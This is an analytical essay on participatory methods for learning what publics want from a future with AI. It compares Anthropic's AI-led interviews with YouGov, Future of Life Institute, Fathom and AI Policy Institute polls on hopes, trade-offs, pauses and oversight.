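# Participatory Methods for Finding Out What Publics Want from a Future with AI

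## Asking the public what future with AI it wants

Participatory methods for studying the future are ways of asking members of the public, rather than specialists, what kind of future they want. They range from ten-minute questionnaires to assemblies that meet over several months. Governments, AI companies and non-profit organisations now use them to ask about artificial intelligence, which a few firms build and which may change work, medicine and politics for nearly everyone. The organisers usually hope to get both a picture of a good future that ordinary people would recognise as their own and some instruction for whoever is making decisions in the meantime.

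### Existential hope and its authors

Much of the vocabulary for positive futures comes from a short technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). Philosophers had already written about existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The report defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It defined the opposite, an existential eucatastrophe ("eucatastrophe" is Tolkien's word), as an event after which the future has much more expected value than before, such as the origin of life or humanity's escape from a worldwide totalitarian regime. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

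The phrase "existential hope" has since taken on a looser meaning. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, which introduces a project of the non-profit Foresight Institute, uses it to mean the belief that humanity can flourish and not merely survive. Neither sense specifies what a good outcome would be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that value is "whatever it is we care about and want", but did not specify who "we" are.

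So far, a fairly small group of people has described what a good future with AI would look like. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, each published an essay in the autumn of 2024 on the good that advanced AI could do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta followed with his own in August 2026, which *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) places in a genre of executives' manifestos. Non-profits have sought views more widely, though mostly from experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Planning for Existential Hope* (2018) held that society must first determine its collective future, and proposed to work on this with "global partners and thought leaders". The podcast on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page invites leading experts to describe a positive future. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and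 Sanders, 2025) assigns the task to scientists, who are close to the technology.

Some of the criticism concerns authority. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's and Amodei's essays and observed that the people they most prominently present as beneficiaries, the sick and the poor of the developing world, had no part in writing the future the essays describe. Two essays are weak evidence for a claim about an industry, but the point about authorship needs little more support. The Future of Life Institute's *Futures* programme similarly observes that most of the world's people practise a traditional faith, but strategic discussion of AI largely leaves those faiths out.

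Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related criticism of the study of existential risk. They trace its usual definitions, including the 2015 one, to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that there is value in humans becoming posthuman, that what counts is the total quantity of well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh present needs. They think few people hold all three, but their evidence is only suggestive. A 2007 survey with 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties, but it doesn't show how many other people would agree with them. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, and they say that nobody knows how widely this one is shared. The obvious way to find out is to ask people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want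 from AI* also describes this gap in knowledge, calling a vision of AI going well, grounded in people's concrete aspirations, "largely missing".

### Progress, participation and safety

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways of governing technology, built a programme around this complaint. Its founding paper starts from a conflict between three goals: progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). The founders argue that people who think about powerful technologies tend to assume one of the three must be given up, and that each choice fails in a different way.

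The camp that gives up safety ends up with what the paper calls capitalist acceleration, in which venture-funded firms race to develop the technology and the public takes part only through what it buys and invests in. The camp that gives up participation ends up with authoritarian technocracy, in which a few trusted bodies control the technology and monitor everyone else. The third camp spreads power widely but gives up progress, and ends up with "shared stagnation", in which there is too little investment in things like medicines and nuclear power.

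The founders want a fourth path that keeps all three goods. It needs better ways of finding out what groups value and institutions that can act on the answer. One of their examples comes from Taiwan, where civic technologists used Pol.is, software for collecting and comparing participants' opinions, to find widely supported statements that legislation could build on. In a post announcing the project, Siddarth, Huang and Wang added that good decisions take more deliberate design than collecting public input or leaving matters to experts.

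This trilemma sorts people into camps but does not prove that the three goods are compatible. A public might well vote for less safety or less progress. The founders accept that some trade-offs will remain and ask that people make them with good information about outcomes and preferences. They also concede that many promising mechanisms lack data on how well they work. The argument also depends on participation being worth having, which needs a separate defense.

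### The case in four premises

Advocates of public input draw on several different reasons, and the reasons are easier to judge when set out separately:

1. People whose lives a decision will change should have a say in it.
2. People know their own lives best, including what they would gain or lose from a change.
3. A diverse group notices problems and possibilities that a group of similar experts misses.
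4. A path to which people have consented is more stable than one that others force on them.

Therefore, whoever steers the development of AI should find out what the public wants and give the answer weight.

Premise 1 is a version of what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to the law code of the emperor Justinian and, in its modern form, to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl also saw problems with the principle, since people who pay more tax might then deserve more votes, and Latin Americans could claim a vote in United States elections. AI makes the principle harder to apply because its effects cross borders and companies make many of the decisions. Most of Fung and Gray's contributors would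 extend the principle beyond governments, but "a say" can mean anything from a vote to a rule that decision-makers must review their effects on outsiders. *Position* (2025), which proposes a "right to AI", leans towards a stronger say, with collective ownership of data and oversight by the people concerned. A paper from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) addresses the more basic question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the median human at any cognitive task) at all.

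People could be owed this kind of say even if it improved nothing. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues along these lines that developers who listen to the people whose lives their systems shape are treating those people as equals, whether or not the product gets better. The other three premises are about results.

The second premise resembles an argument in economics. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the "economic calculation problem", a well-documented failure of central planning, and the difficulty of gathering representative information for centralised decisions. A nurse knows which parts of her shift she would gladly hand to a machine, while a planner has to guess. But she knows less about what she would want in a life nobody has yet lived. The premise also doesn't by itself favour asking people as a group. *The Valley Is Terrified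 of AI* (Battelle, 2026) quotes an op-ed in which Zuckerberg recommends "letting people decide what matters to them" as part of a philosophy of individual empowerment. Individual choice can settle whether a person uses an AI assistant for email, but not how a country shares out income if most jobs go.

The support for premise 3 is mostly indirect. Cremer and Kemp note that research on existential risk clusters around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate funding from the very rich, and conclude that it is dangerous to let such a narrow group decide which risks are worth taking. This is a reason to suspect that experts share blind spots, but it doesn't show that a random group of citizens would notice them. That probably depends on what the group learns and how its members discuss it.

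Premise 4 has some experimental support, on a small scale. Wielinga and Buijsman review studies since the 1970s in which people were more satisfied with an outcome, even one that went against them, when they thought the process was fair. People valued having a chance to speak, among other things. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues (2019) let groups discuss and change how an algorithm had divided goods. Participants then thought the division fairer, although 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman allow that participants may simply have seen that they could not improve on it. But consent to a change in a whole economy would have to come from millions of people who, unlike these participants, took no part in the process. As an example at that scale, the Collective Intelligence Project cites China's zero-Covid policy, which the government reversed abruptly after protests,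 although the policy had by then lasted almost three years. *The future as a democratic resource* (2025) gives a different reason, which is that visions of the future help a public to form and to stay committed in adversity.

Critics of public input aim at different parts of this argument:

- Some say that nobody can draw a line around "the affected" or decide how much say each person should get. This is an attack on premise 1. A milder version accepts the premise and complains that volunteers and current AI users are the wrong people to ask.
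- Others doubt that people can know what they would want in a world unlike their own, and point to answers that shift with the wording or once a price appears. They reject premise 2.
- Premise 3 is the target for those who think laypeople lack the technical knowledge, or that organisers' briefings and the pull of the group will steer them.
- Against premise 4, sceptics reply that an assembly's consent does not bind people who never heard of it, and that a sponsor who asks and then ignores the answer may cause more resentment than one who never asked.

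A critic could also accept all four premises and still dispute the conclusion, arguing that majorities can want bad things, that consultation is too slow for a fast-moving technology, or that individual choice in the market is enough participation.

### Five meanings of "what the public wants"

A politician who says the public wants or dreads a future in which AI does most paid work could mean any of five things.

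One kind of answer is a *hope*, which is something a person would like AI to bring, stated without weighing its drawbacks or what it rules out. An example is "I'd like AI to do my job so that I can be at home with my children." Anthropic invited hopes when it asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand.

A *preference* ranks one option above another when a person cannot have both. The same parent, offered a choice between free time on a modest state income and a long week in a secure job, may take the job. That would not contradict the hope, because the parent expressed it without saying what they would give up for it.

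A *considered judgement* is the view a person holds after learning about a question and discussing it with people who differ. By now the parent has heard how a government might fund such an income, and has talked with a carpenter who would hate to stop working and a cleaner who would stop tomorrow. The parent's ranking may or may not change. A considered judgement covers one question at one time. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) aims at a person's whole will. Borrowing from Thomas Hobbes, it defines will as the complete set of final deliberate judgements, across all possible futures, that determine what the person voluntarily does. Nobody could collect such a set in full.

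A *vision* describes a whole desired future, including how its parts fit together. Jerome Glenn, who heads a futures organisation called the Millennium Project, gave one to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre that collects such forecasts. In his ideal 2040, the world has begun to move from a "job economy" to a "self-actualization economy", where nobody needs a job to earn a living or have self-respect. A fuller vision would also have to explain who owns the machines and what schools are for.

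Finally, a *recommendation* is a proposal for action that a group adopts and addresses to someone who could carry it out. For example, an assembly might vote to recommend that the finance ministry test a basic income in two regions where automation has cut jobs. The carpenter and the cleaner could both vote for that without sharing a vision or a preference about work. But a minister who treated the parent's hope as a vote to abolish jobs would be misreading it.

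### The methods

Surveys and mass interviews question people one at a time. The interviews are open-ended, and AI can now conduct them and sort the answers. Other methods add learning and discussion. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members receive balanced briefings and talk in small groups. A citizens' assembly is a type of mini-public, a small group that organisers choose to resemble a larger population. Its members hear experts over several days and vote on joint recommendations. "Alignment assembly" is the Collective Intelligence Project's name for a public-input process tied to a particular decision about AI. In visioning workshops, citizens describe whole futures. The sizes and durations below are rough figures for a typical exercise, and individual exercises often differ from them.

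| Method | Who takes part | How many | For how long | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Random or quota sample of a population | About 1,000 per country, sometimes far more | 10 to 30 minutes | Hopes; preferences, if the questions include a trade-off |
| Mass interview | Volunteers, often users of one product | Thousands; 80,508 for Anthropic | Usually under an hour | Hopes in people's own words, sorted into categories |
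| Deliberative poll | Random sample | A few hundred | A weekend, or several online sessions | First opinions, then considered judgements |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery, usually with quotas for age, sex, education and region | Roughly 50 to 200 | Several days, often spread over months | Recommendations |
| Alignment assembly | A representative sample, or anyone who signs up | Dozens to a few thousand | Under an hour to several weeks | Maps of shared and divisive statements; sometimes draft rules for an AI system |
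| Visioning workshop | Citizens whom the organisers invite or recruit | Ten to a few dozen per workshop | A few hours to a few days | Visions, as stories, pictures or scenarios |

Organisers who want more of each person's time generally have to involve fewer people, so smaller groups tend to produce richer results. Two tests help in judging these results. A result is representative to the extent that the whole population its sponsors attribute it to would have given the same answer under the same conditions. It is action-guiding if it gives an identifiable decision-maker reason to choose one available option over another. For example, the parent's hope for more time at home might be representative in every country but still not help a finance minister write a budget.

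## What surveys and mass interviews record about people's hopes

Hopes are easy to collect but also easy to influence, and two studies from late 2025 show how much the method matters. In December Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to spend ten or fifteen minutes with an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people did. The largest group, 18.8%, mainly wanted to do their jobs better. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, such as disease, poverty and climate change. At about the same time, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for a series that Anthropic (2026) calls the Public Record. In that survey, 48% put curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes. Depending on which study they read, someone might think that people want a good assistant or that they want a cure for cancer.

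| | Interviews | Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Claude users in 159 countries who accepted an invitation | Members of YouGov's US online panel aged 16 and over, with weights to match the census |
| Question | What AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand | Their top hopes for AI |
| Form of answer | Their own words, with follow-up questions | Three choices from a list of 17 |
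| How Anthropic counted | One main category per person, out of nine | Every choice, so the shares can add up to 300% |
| Most common answers | Professional excellence 18.8%, personal transformation 13.7%, life management 13.5%, time freedom 11.1% | Curing disease 48%, helping people with disabilities 36%, technological progress 23%, making life easier 23% |

### Why the two studies differ

Part of the gap between 48% and 9.4% arises because the survey allowed each person three choices, while each interview was counted under one category. If people had chosen at random, each of the survey's 17 items would have got about 18%, and each of the nine interview categories about 11%. If everyone used all three choices, curing disease received 16% of the choices made. That is much closer to 9.4% but still higher, and the 9.4% covers poverty, climate and inequality as well as disease. The survey also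 doesn't show how many of the 48% would have chosen a cure if they could name only one hope, which could be nearly all of them or hardly any.

The interview results label each person only by their main hope, so they leave out whatever else that person wanted. Only 8.4% had learning as their main hope, but 33% mentioned it at some point as a benefit of AI. Counting every hope would presumably raise the figure for societal transformation too. We can't estimate the increase from the learning figures, because most of that 33% were describing a benefit they already had.

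The two groups also differ. Claude users had already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and 81% of them said it had taken a step towards what they wanted, so their hopes were apparently close to what AI products already do. Their hopes also varied somewhat by region. Learning was the main hope of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia, compared with 8% worldwide, and East Asians were the most likely to want financial independence (15%).

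Anthropic could easily test the population explanation by looking at the 2,717 people in its survey who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. If 48% of them also chose curing disease, heavy AI use would explain little.

The gap between the two studies' figures on job loss probably comes more from how they measured concern than from whom they sampled. About 25% of North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy when the interviewer asked what could go wrong. The survey presented a list of 20 possible harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, which for job loss was 64% of Americans. The figure was still 54% among people who used AI at work every day, though Claude users who volunteer for an interview may be more optimistic than that group.

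More direct evidence about lists comes from April 2026, when YouGov's AI interviewer asked 1,184 American members of its panel what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. YouGov counted every theme that a person raised, so a single-label rule could not have lowered the figures. Even so, only 18% talked about health, science and wellbeing, while 63% talked about everyday uses. The comparison is loose, since participants had opted in to the interview and the opening prompt invited complaints as well as hopes. Still, the result makes the gap hard to attribute to Claude users or single labels alone.

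A list works partly by reminding people. Someone who would never think of Alzheimer's when asked for a wish may choose it from a list, and may care about it more than whatever came to mind first. An open question records only what comes to mind unprompted. The drawback of a list is that people can't choose a hope it leaves out.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Anthropic's report gives the interview question as what AI would "do for you". In the transcripts that three participants later published, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*, the question was slightly more personal, asking what they would choose if AI could help with "anything in your life". One wanted help with research and planning for side projects, another wanted an assistant to keep a calendar and buy the groceries, and the third wanted guidance on rigging 3D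 models. These are sensible answers to a question about one's own life, as curing cancer is to a question about hopes for AI in general. Perhaps surprisingly, as many as 9.4% of interviewees answered the personal question with a hope for society. Some had personal reasons, including a Polish software engineer who hoped for a cure for a daughter's neural disorder.

### What an AI interviewer adds

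AI-led interviewing is a recent method, which Anthropic tried on 1,250 professionals before opening its interviewer to all Claude users. Researchers choose the main questions, a model conducts the conversation and adds its own follow-up questions, and a model then sorts the transcripts. According to Anthropic, researchers check and interpret the findings. The method combines the scale of a questionnaire with some of the detail of a conversation, but the model can influence the answers at several points.

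In all three published transcripts, the interviewer asked what the person had last used a chatbot for before asking the magic wand question. One person had been writing code, another fixing a wifi problem, and the third building software. This order may have affected the answers, since describing a small technical task could lead people to wish for help with similar tasks.

The follow-up questions matter even more, because one of Anthropic's main findings depends on them. Many people first talked about productivity, then about family, rest or peace of mind once the interviewer asked what lay behind this. Anthropic concluded that most of the visions come down to a desire to live better and not merely work faster. That may well be right, but in *Interview with Claude*, after the participant had described the assistant, the interviewer suggested that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth"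 and asked if that sounded right, and the participant said yes. In another transcript the interviewer asked what having AI handle the small tasks would "free you up to actually do", which assumes that the small tasks were not the point. Anthropic could use its existing transcripts to measure how much the follow-ups influenced people's answers, by sorting each person's first answer separately from what they said afterwards.

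The interviewer also praised people freely, telling one participant that an answer was "beautifully articulated". Survey organisations usually train human interviewers to stay neutral, since approval can encourage people to say more of the same. But the praise doesn't seem to have made everyone agreeable. The participant in *Interview with Claude* used the last question to tell Anthropic that it didn't know everything, and to ask whether its staff considered a single mother in data entry redundant.

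That interview also shows what a single category leaves out. The participant, a visual-effects artist with ADHD, wanted an assistant that would remember things, which fits well in Anthropic's "life management" category. But they had also lost so much work to AI video tools that they planned to leave the profession. When the interviewer asked how they reconciled the assistant with such harms, they said they didn't try to. Their hope is real, but it doesn't mean they are content with where AI is going.

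Another problem with using a model to sort the answers is that the categories overlap. Anthropic filed a quotation from a software engineer in Mexico who leaves work on time to collect the children under time freedom, but it could also belong under productivity. Such errors would move people between the personal categories, where the shares are close together. They are less likely to explain the gap with the survey, because a wish to cure cancer is hard to mistake for a wish to manage one's email.

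Supporters of the method value the candid answers it gets. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, reports that 97.6% of participants gave a substantive answer about their hopes, and suggests that people confide more when the listener can't judge them. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products replied that plain open-ended questions had drawn equally personal answers. Neither claim is backed by a controlled comparison. The obvious one would give half the participants an ordinary text box instead.

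### An experiment to separate the causes

Since nearly everything differed between Anthropic's two studies, comparing their results can't settle how much each difference contributed. An experiment could get much closer. Researchers would draw one sample from the general public and another from Claude users. Within each sample, they would assign people at random in three ways:

- to an open question or a list
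- to a question about their own lives or about AI in general
- to an interview that begins with their last use of a chatbot, or to one that doesn't

This makes 16 groups. Everyone would name up to three hopes and mark the most important, so that researchers could count the same answers under both rules. Both people and a model would sort the open answers. With 1,000 people per group, the experiment would need 16,000 people, about a fifth of the number Anthropic interviewed.

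The list and the personal wording would probably matter most, although that is a guess from loose comparisons. The experiment would give weaker evidence about the effect of population than about the other factors, because nobody can assign people at random to be Claude users. A difference between the two samples might be due to age, occupation or country rather than Claude use.

### Choosing among far futures

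The hopes in both Anthropic studies mostly concern things people can already picture. The Future of Life Institute made an early attempt to ask about much stranger futures in 2017, when its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, published the book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers whether they wanted AI far beyond human level, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Respondents also chose among twelve scenarios from the book.

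The scenarios come closer to visions than anything in the Anthropic studies, because each combines an outcome with some account of how society works. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and superintelligences live together peacefully thanks to property rights. In the "egalitarian utopia", peace comes from abolishing property and guaranteeing everyone an income. Under the "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good.

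At least four of the options ("conquerors", "zookeeper", "1984" and "self-destruction") describe disasters that hardly anyone would choose, which leaves eight or fewer real choices. Some names are loaded, such as "enslaved god" for a superintelligence that humans confine and use. The description of the benevolent dictator also stipulates that most people approve, which a sceptic would doubt.

Tegmark published the answers of the first 14,866 people as charts, without written percentages, and planned to update them as more came in. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* later reported that the survey had drawn over 50,000 people. The institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited subscribers to take part, and other readers could find the survey on the institute's website. Even with more responses, the results would describe people interested enough in superintelligence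 to fill in a questionnaire about it, not the public as a whole.

For *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute put a narrower question to 2,000 American adults, a broader sample than it had used eight years earlier. Respondents read short definitions before they answered. About 64% wanted developers either to wait for proof that people can safely control superhuman AI or never to build it. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute described the public's preference for strong, independent oversight as a "clear mandate".

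The 64% combines people who would wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe, and who may be looking forward to it, with people who never want it. The institute separated these groups for expert-level AI, where 40% would halt development until it is safe and controllable and 17% would never allow it. So most of those who objected would accept the technology once it met that condition. Their answers concern how AI should be developed and reveal little about which future they hope for. The poll also can't confirm or contradict the 2017 survey, because both the people and the questions changed.

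### Answers made up on the spot

Few people have thought much about superhuman AI, but nearly anyone can answer a survey question about it. When people make up an answer on the spot, without a settled opinion, researchers call it a non-attitude.

People's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI seem to depend on how the question is worded and which answers are offered. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until early 2024) includes two polls from the spring of 2023. In March, Public First offered six possible answers, and the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years at 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

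"Don't know" responses give a rough idea of how common the problem is. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans (full questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*), about 10% said they didn't know whether they supported developing AI, and 15% said they didn't know how bad the harmful consequences of AI would be if they happened. In a poll of US voters reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 21% didn't know whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Without a "don't know" option, many of these people would have been counted as supporters or opponents. Others with no real opinion probably chose a side anyway.

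A related worry is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Polls about slowing AI seem at first to offer good evidence of it. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. In March, when Public First offered three options, only 33% chose slowing down, while 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate.

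But the main reason is probably the missing middle option rather than agreement bias, since people who were content with the current pace could not say so. The AI Policy Institute's poll also asked people to choose between slowing down and speeding up, with no statement to agree with, and 72% chose slowing down. If a habit of agreeing had inflated the 62%, the direct choice should have produced a lower figure.

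GovAI's 2018 survey randomly divided its sample into thirds and showed each a different version of a statement. One version said that AI requires careful management, another said that robots do, and the third said that both do. Between 81% and 84% of each group agreed. The similar results could mean that people had a firm view about new technology, or that they would have agreed with almost any statement. Including a reversed statement, that AI needs no special management, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

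Sponsors can affect survey results by choosing which questions to ask, what information to give respondents and whether to publish. AI Impacts warns that two organisations that poll on AI, Rethink Priorities and Data for Progress, may be selective about which results they publish. The best way to test for a sponsor's influence is to compare polls by different sponsors on one issue, such as the proposal to pause AI development, which was the subject of several polls in 2023.

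| Poll in 2023 | What people considered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | A six-month pause on some AI development, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
| Follow-up, 11 April | A six-month pause on some AI development | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | A pause on AI research, after messages for and against | 51% | 25% |
| YouGov, 5 June | A six-month pause on some AI development | 56% | 20% |
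| AI Policy Institute, 21 July | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The group that advocates caution recorded the lowest support, and a commercial pollster whose respondents had just read a message in favour recorded the highest. What respondents read before answering seems to have mattered more here than who paid for the survey, although a sponsor can decide what they read.

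### Which answers hold up

Defenders of polling can reasonably reply that although no question is perfectly neutral, an answer that holds up across many wordings and sponsors with different interests is probably informative. Support led opposition by at least 24 points in every pause poll, even when people had read arguments on both sides. But the level of support ranged over 20 points, and only some polls found a majority in favor of a pause.

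The voter poll in PC Gamer's report found that 63% agreed regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, close to the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll. But the polls asked different questions, and the 64% includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe. Support for prevention may also be less firm than the 63% suggests, because only 17% chose "never" when asked about expert-level AI. That is a different technology, so the comparison is only suggestive. Together, the two polls support the conclusion that most Americans don't want companies to develop superintelligence without conditions.

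In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Anthropic's survey a few weeks later asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Only 27% put slowing down for safety among their top three choices, compared with 47% for legal liability for companies and 44% for putting safety before growth. People may well support a pause when a pollster proposes it but want other things more. Questions that state what people would have to give up for each option are a better way to find out how much they want it.

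Stable results can also be wrong, because polls that share a flaw, such as leaving out a middle option, can all produce the same error. A percentage can also stay the same while individual respondents change their minds, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers would have to question the same people again to detect this. The participant who published *anthropic research subject #80,508* did so informally and found three months later that their thinking had hardly changed, but someone who builds software with AI and keeps a copy of the interview is likely to have firmer views than most.

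Medicine is the hope that appears most consistently across these studies. It came first in Anthropic's survey, and healthcare was the leading theme among interviewees who wanted AI to transform society. In YouGov's interviews, health and science was one of only two themes out of 13 that people discussed in mostly positive terms. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the top reasons to develop advanced AI included solving major scientific and social challenges. Anthropic is an AI company and the Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of AI companies, so they have little reason to bias this answer in the same direction. Medicine is probably the most widely shared hope for AI's effect on society, although the number of people who mention it depends heavily on whether anyone prompts them.

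## Preferences when a desired future has a cost

Curing disease may be the most popular hope for AI, but counting hopes can't show what people would give up for it. Suppose everyone in a town hopes for new medicines and hopes to keep a secure job, so a poll finds 100% support for both. The town must then choose between a future where cures arrive quickly but most paid work disappears, and one where most people keep their jobs but medicine improves slowly. The residents might split evenly or all choose the same future, and the poll results would be identical either way. Counting how many hopes each future satisfies wouldn't show which one residents prefer, because it treats all hopes as equally important.

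A pollster can add the missing drawbacks to a question in several ways. The simplest is an "even if" question, which attaches a drawback to one proposal. A forced pair makes people choose between two proposals, and a choice experiment repeats this with many pairs whose features vary at random.

### Twenty principles and their price

The firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 Americans online in January and February 2026 for Fathom, an AI governance non-profit that takes no money from corporations. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents first rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI, then saw the principles with costs attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

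Child safety was rated highest, at 90%. Fathom reports this as the share who called it "very important", but Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports it as the share who said "important". Fathom commissioned the survey, so its label deserves more weight. Still, 90% would be remarkably high for the stronger answer, since principles near the bottom of the ranking got between 36% and 43%. Even near-unanimous support for child safety doesn't settle which policy people want. Fathom found that the public split between checking products before launch and releasing them faster with ongoing monitoring.

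Mentioning trade-offs barely changed support for the other leading principles. 87% still rated accountability for harm as important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% still rated verification as important "even if it slows innovation". These figures are for "total importance", which presumably includes people who thought a principle only somewhat important, so they are not directly comparable with the 90%.

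The accountability result is weak evidence that people would accept drawbacks to get what they want. Liability is one of the main ways to hold a company accountable, so this drawback is almost part of the proposal, and it falls on companies rather than respondents. Slower innovation could hurt respondents, for example by delaying a treatment, but they weren't told how long the delay would be. People may accept a delay of a month and reject one of ten years.

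The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) has the same weakness. Most of the 36,405 adults polled in 34 countries wanted nations to work together even if that meant compromising on some national interests, but each person could imagine a compromise they would hardly notice. Fabre's *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025) offers a better model because it examines how support depends on the size of the transfers and on which countries take part.

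### When principles compete

In the last part of the survey, respondents could no longer call everything important.

| Option with more support | Share | Alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that work keeps its meaning and economic security | 66% | Let market forces decide | 23% |
| Active support for workers | 59% | Adaptation through the market | 32% |
| Shared decision-making | 53% | Leave decisions to companies | 35% |
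| Public AI infrastructure | 50% | Private companies | 37% |
| International coordination on AGI | 49% | Full US control of its AI development | 41% |

The pairs show that people can care little about an issue and still clearly prefer one option when they have to choose. Only 36% had rated it very important for government to build public AI infrastructure, which put it near the bottom of the list, but in the pairs it beat private provision by 13 points.

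The closest result concerned AGI. When Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing its development until people understand the risks better. The drop from 83% to 49% can't be read as the effect of a trade-off, because the two questions are about different things. Someone who wants Congress to slow AI down without consulting other countries would support slowing and also choose full US control. Axios reports a fairer measure, in which support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% once it would require the United States to cede control.

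Still, 49% chose coordination over full control, which seems to involve the same sacrifice that only 34% would accept. One possible reason is that people can reject a single proposal without thinking about what they would lose, but are reminded of the loss when they choose between two options. Differences in wording may also have mattered. Fathom concludes that people want AI they can trust, "but not at the cost of American leadership". That is too strong, since coordination led by eight points and Republicans were the only group to favour national control.

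Other polls suggest that even Republicans' support for national control depends on the alternative. When Gallup offered a choice between working on AI with a larger group of allies, with a smaller group, or independently, only 19% of Republicans chose the last. "Allies" sounds friendlier than "international coordination", and a country can work with allies without giving up control.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025. The survey asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, and listed seven answers in random order. The most common answer was "None of the above". More than half of those who gave another answer chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Yet 72% of the sample had rated the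 importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Wanting one's country to lead evidently doesn't rule out trusting an international body.

People who cared more about monitoring AI were also more likely to choose the multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point importance scale raised the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23%, with other factors held constant. But Sargent and colleagues did not mention a loss of American control, so their results don't contradict the fall from 47% to 34%. They read "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, though it could also express distrust of every candidate. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, international scientific organisations were among the public's top choices to determine how advanced AI develops, which fits the RAND result.

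### The power of the rival option

The AI Policy Institute showed how much the alternative matters when it polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports three pairs built from the same three policies:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
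- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Together these give a clear order, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation third. Such an order was not guaranteed, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The public as a whole then has no ranking, even though each person does.

The pairs also show that one result can mislead on its own. A campaigner could accurately report that 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, and an opponent could just as accurately report that 21% did. Similarly, 57% of voters preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred it to data centres with guardrails. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from May 2026, compared two replies to an argument about competition with China. A call to build data centres responsibly had a net rating 40 points higher than a call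 to slow or stop building them.

The three pairs in *AI Toplines* (2026) do not present regulation "with the counterargument attached", which is how the AI Policy Institute describes its central questions. The questionnaire says that standards would help prevent bioweapons and loss of control, but mentions no drawback. It also mentions no cost of a guaranteed "off switch", so the 86% who wanted one expressed something closer to a hope than a preference.

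Other questions in the poll did give both sides. After reading that a formal safety review could create red tape and slow innovation, 65% of voters supported it and 19% opposed it. Voters also supported shared safety standards with other countries, by 55% to 26%, after reading that such agreements could give foreign governments influence over American companies. A majority therefore still supports oversight after reading the usual objections, at least when pollsters present them in a sentence or two.

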